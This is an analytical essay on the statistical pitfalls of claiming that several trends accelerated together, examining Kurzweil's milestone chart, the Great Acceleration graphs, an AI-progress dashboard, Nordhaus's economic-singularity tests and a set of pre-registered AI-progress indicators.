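Suppose an analyst collects twelve unrelated series, each with one break at a random time in the same five years. Twelve series contain 495 groups of four. Each group has a 2.7 percent chance that all four breaks fall within twelve months of each other, so about 13 groups should do so by chance.

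Because the groups share members, those with matching dates tend to occur together. Even so, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one of the five calendar years contains four or more of the twelve dates. The chance is higher still if the twelve months can start at any time. A reader who sees only four matching series might think the chance of a coincidence was 2.7 percent, when the full set of twelve was almost certain to contain one like it. Showing all twelve series would solve this problem by letting the reader see how many broke at other times.

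An honest analyst who draws only one chart can still produce a misleading one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken made this point in a 2013 paper on what they called "the garden of forking paths". If a researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one on different data, the ordinary error rate no longer applies. For example, an analyst who notices that AI revenue has surged may sensibly choose revenue as the best measure of diffusion, but might just as sensibly have chosen ChatGPT's user numbers if those had surged instead.

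Three possible start dates, two axes, two kinds of smoothing and two versions of the data give 24 ways to analyse one series. If each had a 5 percent chance of finding a false break and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be 71 percent. The results aren't independent, because the analyses use much of the same data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

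Overlapping series can also agree without adding much evidence. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that world population, world output and six financial indices all point to roughly the same date for a singularity, when growth would become infinite. However, some of the indices cover single countries, while others cover whole regions or the world. A national stock market that is part of a world index helps pull both towards the same date.

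### Milestones that come ever closer

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time from each major milestone in cosmic and human history to the next against how long ago it happened. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking toward the present. Kurzweil expects this acceleration to lead to a singularity in 2045.

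The physicist Theodore Modis collected the data for this chart. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explains that two of his fourteen lists of milestones were not independent. One came to him without dates, which he added himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, which was the average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources. The dates are also less exact than they look, since Modis says each is generally the average of a cluster of events.

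The choice of milestones could by itself create the appearance of acceleration, because people know more about recent events and list more of them. Suppose something equally important had happened every year for the past thousand years. A person asked to list ten milestones might pick events from 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, and the points make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although the pace of events never changed. In a similar list drawn up in 1900, history would have appeared to speed up towards 1900.

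Modis's account of his data suggests that something like this could have happened. Most of his lists covered only part of history, and each specialist concentrated on their own field, so the milestones don't have comparable importance. Change may still have accelerated, and world output certainly grows much faster now than it did in antiquity, but a list of milestones is a poor way to measure how much change has accelerated.

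Milestones can be used to make forecasts. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that if the exponential pattern held, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that an exponential would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. His own S-curve puts the next one around 2033.

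But Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. An admirer of Kurzweil could add the smartphone, deep learning and ChatGPT, and without a rule fixed in advance, nobody could say who was right. S-curves can also mislead. In the same 2012 chapter, Modis repeated an earlier forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 percent of the population, though he expected it to rise again much later. By the mid-2020s, about two-thirds of all people were online.

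Baciak and colleagues read the history of AI much as Kurzweil read the history of the universe. They say that early eras were decades apart and that recent ones are only a few years apart, and they call this change the "defining signature" of punctuated equilibrium. In biology, where the term comes from, it means long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts, and the gaps between bursts don't have to shrink. The eras they identify don't get steadily shorter either.

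| Era of AI | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1943 to 1956 | 13 years |
| Symbolic | 1956 to 1986 | 30 years |
| Statistical | 1986 to 2012 | 26 years |
| Deep learning | 2012 to 2017 | 5 years |
| Generative | 2017 to the present | at least 9 years |

The gaps of a few years come from dividing the current era into four shorter epochs, which begin with the transformer (the design behind today's language models), GPT-3, ChatGPT and OpenAI's first reasoning model. Comparing these with the earlier eras mixes major divisions with minor ones. A historian who divided the years from 1956 to 1986 just as finely would find short gaps too. The first three epochs lasted about 36, 29 and 22 months, but the fourth had already lasted 26 months by November 2026. Baciak and colleagues could restore the pattern of shrinking gaps by naming a fifth epoch that had already begun, so the pattern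 is hard to disprove.

They also cite the ECI's April 2024 break as independent support. But that date falls within their third epoch, five months before the next boundary, and they suggest the break reflects a broader shift, with reasoning models only one part of it. The ECI's shape also fits punctuated equilibrium poorly, because the theory predicts a flat line with sudden steps and the ECI was already rising steadily before the break.

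They do propose a numerical rule, though they haven't yet applied it to data. Under this rule, a transition occurs when entropy, a measure of how evenly use is spread across AI systems, rises faster than a set threshold. The rule could miss the clearest cases, such as a sudden takeover by one product, because entropy falls when use becomes concentrated. If four systems each have a quarter of all use, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them then takes 85 percent and leaves the others with 5 percent each, the entropy falls to 0.59.

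### The Great Acceleration

An overlay can also show a real change. In 2015 the climate scientist Will Steffen and four colleagues published 24 graphs covering the years 1750 to 2010, under the name "the Great Acceleration". Twelve show human activity, such as population, output and energy use, and the other twelve show the state of the planet, such as carbon dioxide in the air and ocean acidity. Many of the lines seem to rise sharply around 1950.

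The graphs have linear axes, on which steady exponential growth would also seem to take off, so growth rates are a better test of acceleration. World population rose from about 1.65 billion in 1900 to 2.5 billion in 1950 and 6.1 billion in 2000. It grew about 0.8 percent a year in the first half of the century and 1.8 percent in the second, so growth did speed up. The rate has since fallen below 1 percent a year, but this is hard to see on a linear axis because a slower rate applied to a larger population still adds many people.

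Not all 24 graphs support a common date. The records of paper production and new motor vehicles start only in the 1960s, so they can't show what happened in 1950. The share of land used for farming has no sharp upturn around mid-century, and heavy ozone loss over Antarctica came decades later. Two world wars also held down population growth before 1950, so part of the later increase may be a recovery.

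The series are far from independent, because more people with higher incomes use more energy, water and paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence against coincidence. But the case for a shared cause is much stronger here than for the four AI trends, because chemistry and economics explain most of the links. For example, burning more fuel puts more carbon dioxide into the air.

In March 2024 a committee of geologists voted twelve to four against declaring a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene, starting in 1952. Opponents objected mainly that people had been changing the planet for thousands of years, first through farming and later industry, and that these changes reached different regions at different times. One can therefore accept that growth sped up after the Second World War, which the vote did not address, and still doubt that a single date marks the start of a new age.

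### A dashboard of AI trends

Globaia's page on AI shows many series side by side instead of on a shared axis. It covers the ECI, METR's time horizons, seven individual benchmarks, training compute, job advertisements that mention AI agents, and METR's findings about Anthropic. Next to the ECI chart, it states, "Capability is accelerating faster than any prior general-purpose technology on record." The chart includes no earlier technology, so readers can't use it to compare AI with electricity or the steam engine.

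Several of the panels would look dramatic even without a change of pace. Designers of new benchmarks usually choose problems that current models can't solve, so scores start near the bottom and can only stay there or rise. A page of recent benchmarks will therefore contain many steep lines in any year when AI is improving. Job advertisements for AI agents rose from almost none before 2024 to about 48,000, but part of that rise may come from employers using a new name for work they already wanted done.

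The compute panel gives two incompatible growth rates for training compute. One is fivefold a year, which means doubling about every five months. The other is doubling every nine months, which means growing only 2.5-fold a year. Globaia's figure of more than 10,000-fold growth since 2020 fits the first rate, which reaches that total in under six years, while the second would take ten. A reader who took the slower rate as the past and the faster one as the present would mistake the error for an acceleration.

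Until November 2026, the capability chart used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Globaia says it switched because the latest version of that index had re-scored only the newest models, which is a good reason. ECI scores also differ between editions. The dashboard gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 125.8 in the data that Epoch AI used to find its break. The average rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2 is about 14 points a year with the lower starting score and about 13 with the higher one.

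Another chart shows the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that the company thinks Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task and a person approves the result. Anthropic rated 378 kinds of task each month, and the share was 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent from March to August 2026. The rise is large, but it slowed after May when measured in log-odds, the scale that suits a share. The gain was about 2.6 in the two months to May and only 0.9 in the next three. The series is too short to show whether this slowdown was real, and Anthropic made the ratings partly with its own models.

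Globaia includes many of the necessary warnings in the text below its charts, which is much more cautious than the headings above them. It tells readers to watch whether the ECI's jump in November was a one-off. It also says that a single jump fits METR's data on Anthropic as well as a self-reinforcing loop does.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by plotting the doubling times of many AI measures, with margins of error, next to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stretching a chart's axes doesn't change a doubling time. But according to its caption, the chart covers selected measures "that exhibit exponential growth", so it leaves out measures that grew in other ways. An exponential fit also assumes a constant growth rate, so the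 chart can show that these measures grow faster than Moore's law, but not that their growth has sped up.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus took a better approach by working out what a sudden acceleration should look like before he examined the data. He asked whether computers could push economic growth above 20 percent a year. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change.

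If the elasticity between workers and computers is below one, growth eventually slows to the pace of whatever computers can't replace. If it is above one, cheaper computing takes a growing share of total costs. Computers then help to produce more computers, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital whose productivity improved by 10 percent a year. Growth stayed unremarkable for about 70 years and then became explosive.

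This model gave him six tests for the American economy, which he applied to data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result | Time to 20 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | ambiguous | |
| Productivity growth is rising | failed | |
| Capital's share of income is rising | passed | about 100 years |
| Ratio of capital to output is rising faster and faster | failed | |
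| Information technology's share of capital is rising | passed | more than 100 years |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside the technology industry | failed | |

The productivity result was the clearest failure. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, peaked in the 1950s and was only about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus also tested whether consumer spending was shifting towards the goods that were improving fastest, which would speed up overall growth. Instead, the share spent on those goods fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

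He didn't treat the two passed tests as proof of acceleration. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth takes off when that share exceeds 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 at that rate. Converting a passed test into a date this way shows how weak the evidence is.

The tests measure the economy, so they could miss a change in AI itself. A laboratory's models could improve twice as fast for years before national statistics showed any effect. Nordhaus admits that productivity could speed up for reasons unrelated to computers, so even if the economy passed that test, we would need other evidence that computers were the cause.

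The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of the original six and adds nine, including interest rates and electricity generation. It dropped the ratio of capital to output, among others. The lab argues that if capital could produce output almost without workers, each unit of capital would eventually produce more and the ratio would fall, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise. The ratio is of little use as a test while they disagree about which result would be evidence of a singularity.

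For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates what might have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value higher than 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one higher than 95 percent counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six showed neither. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

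Six of the twelve indicators show mild or strong evidence, compared with about 2.4 expected if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. That gap overstates the evidence for a recent break, because several indicators measure closely related things and the rule deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both of the strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are long upward trends that continued, so they support steady change rather than a recent break.

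The rule is still useful because it makes a single good year less persuasive. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He saw this as a sign that investments in AI were beginning to pay off, but said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth. In July the lab's tracker still rated labour productivity as neutral.

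### How Todd's five indicators turned out

Todd did something similar for AI progress in spring 2026. He judged the evidence for an acceleration inconclusive and named five things to watch. Because he chose them in advance, he couldn't later pick only the series that had sped up.

Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's own scores that Claude Mythos Preview would have a time horizon on METR's tasks of about 40 hours at 50 percent success and 6 hours at 80 percent. He considered the 80 percent figure the one to watch. METR's result was at least 16 hours at 50 percent success, but it is very uncertain and fits both the old trend and a large acceleration. At the old pace of one doubling every four months, Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to about 17 by then.

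Todd also asked whether the next one or two big models would score above the trend on the ECI. They did not clearly do so. On later scores, GPT-6 Astra was about four points above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models at its release in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range in November. Both scores were consistent with the old trend.

The answer was clearer from Anthropic's revenue, because its growth had slowed to about OpenAI's rate by the third quarter. But OpenAI's growth had risen in the meantime, a possibility Todd's question didn't cover.

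The estimates of how much AI helps AI researchers did improve, the fourth thing he hoped for. In the spring, he thought AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI alone was now speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most bullish forecaster had put the chance of a pace this fast below 4 percent. This is the strongest evidence for acceleration among the five, but it covers only one company, and outsiders can't check most of the data.

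Todd's last indicator was whether the price of renting computing power would keep rising. A continued rise would suggest that AI was becoming useful faster than companies could add chips. His figures end in the spring, so they can't show whether the rise lasted. A shortage of new chips could also raise the price, even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

Todd's list would have been a stricter test if he had set a numerical threshold for each question. "Above trend" could mean one point or ten, so a supporter and a sceptic can both cite GPT-6 Astra's score as evidence. Still, the results were mixed enough that his original verdict continued to look reasonable for the industry as a whole, though the case for an acceleration at Anthropic had become much stronger.

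### A short checklist

Someone who wants to show that several trends have changed pace together can make the case much more convincing with four precautions.

1. Choose the series, their start dates and the size of change that counts before looking at the latest data. If the idea came from a chart, test it on data that weren't in the chart.
2. Show every series considered, including the ones that did not break. For AI, that means putting training compute and ChatGPT's weekly users on the same page as the ECI and Anthropic's revenue.
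3. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable scales, start dates and versions of the data, and report how far the date and size of the break move. Use unsmoothed data to find the date.
4. Make a forecast that could fail. At the old pace, the record ECI score should be between about 182 and 188 in November 2027, depending on whether Claude Fable 5.2's score was unusually high for the trend. If the whole frontier doubles its pace from November 2026, the record should be between about 196 and 202.
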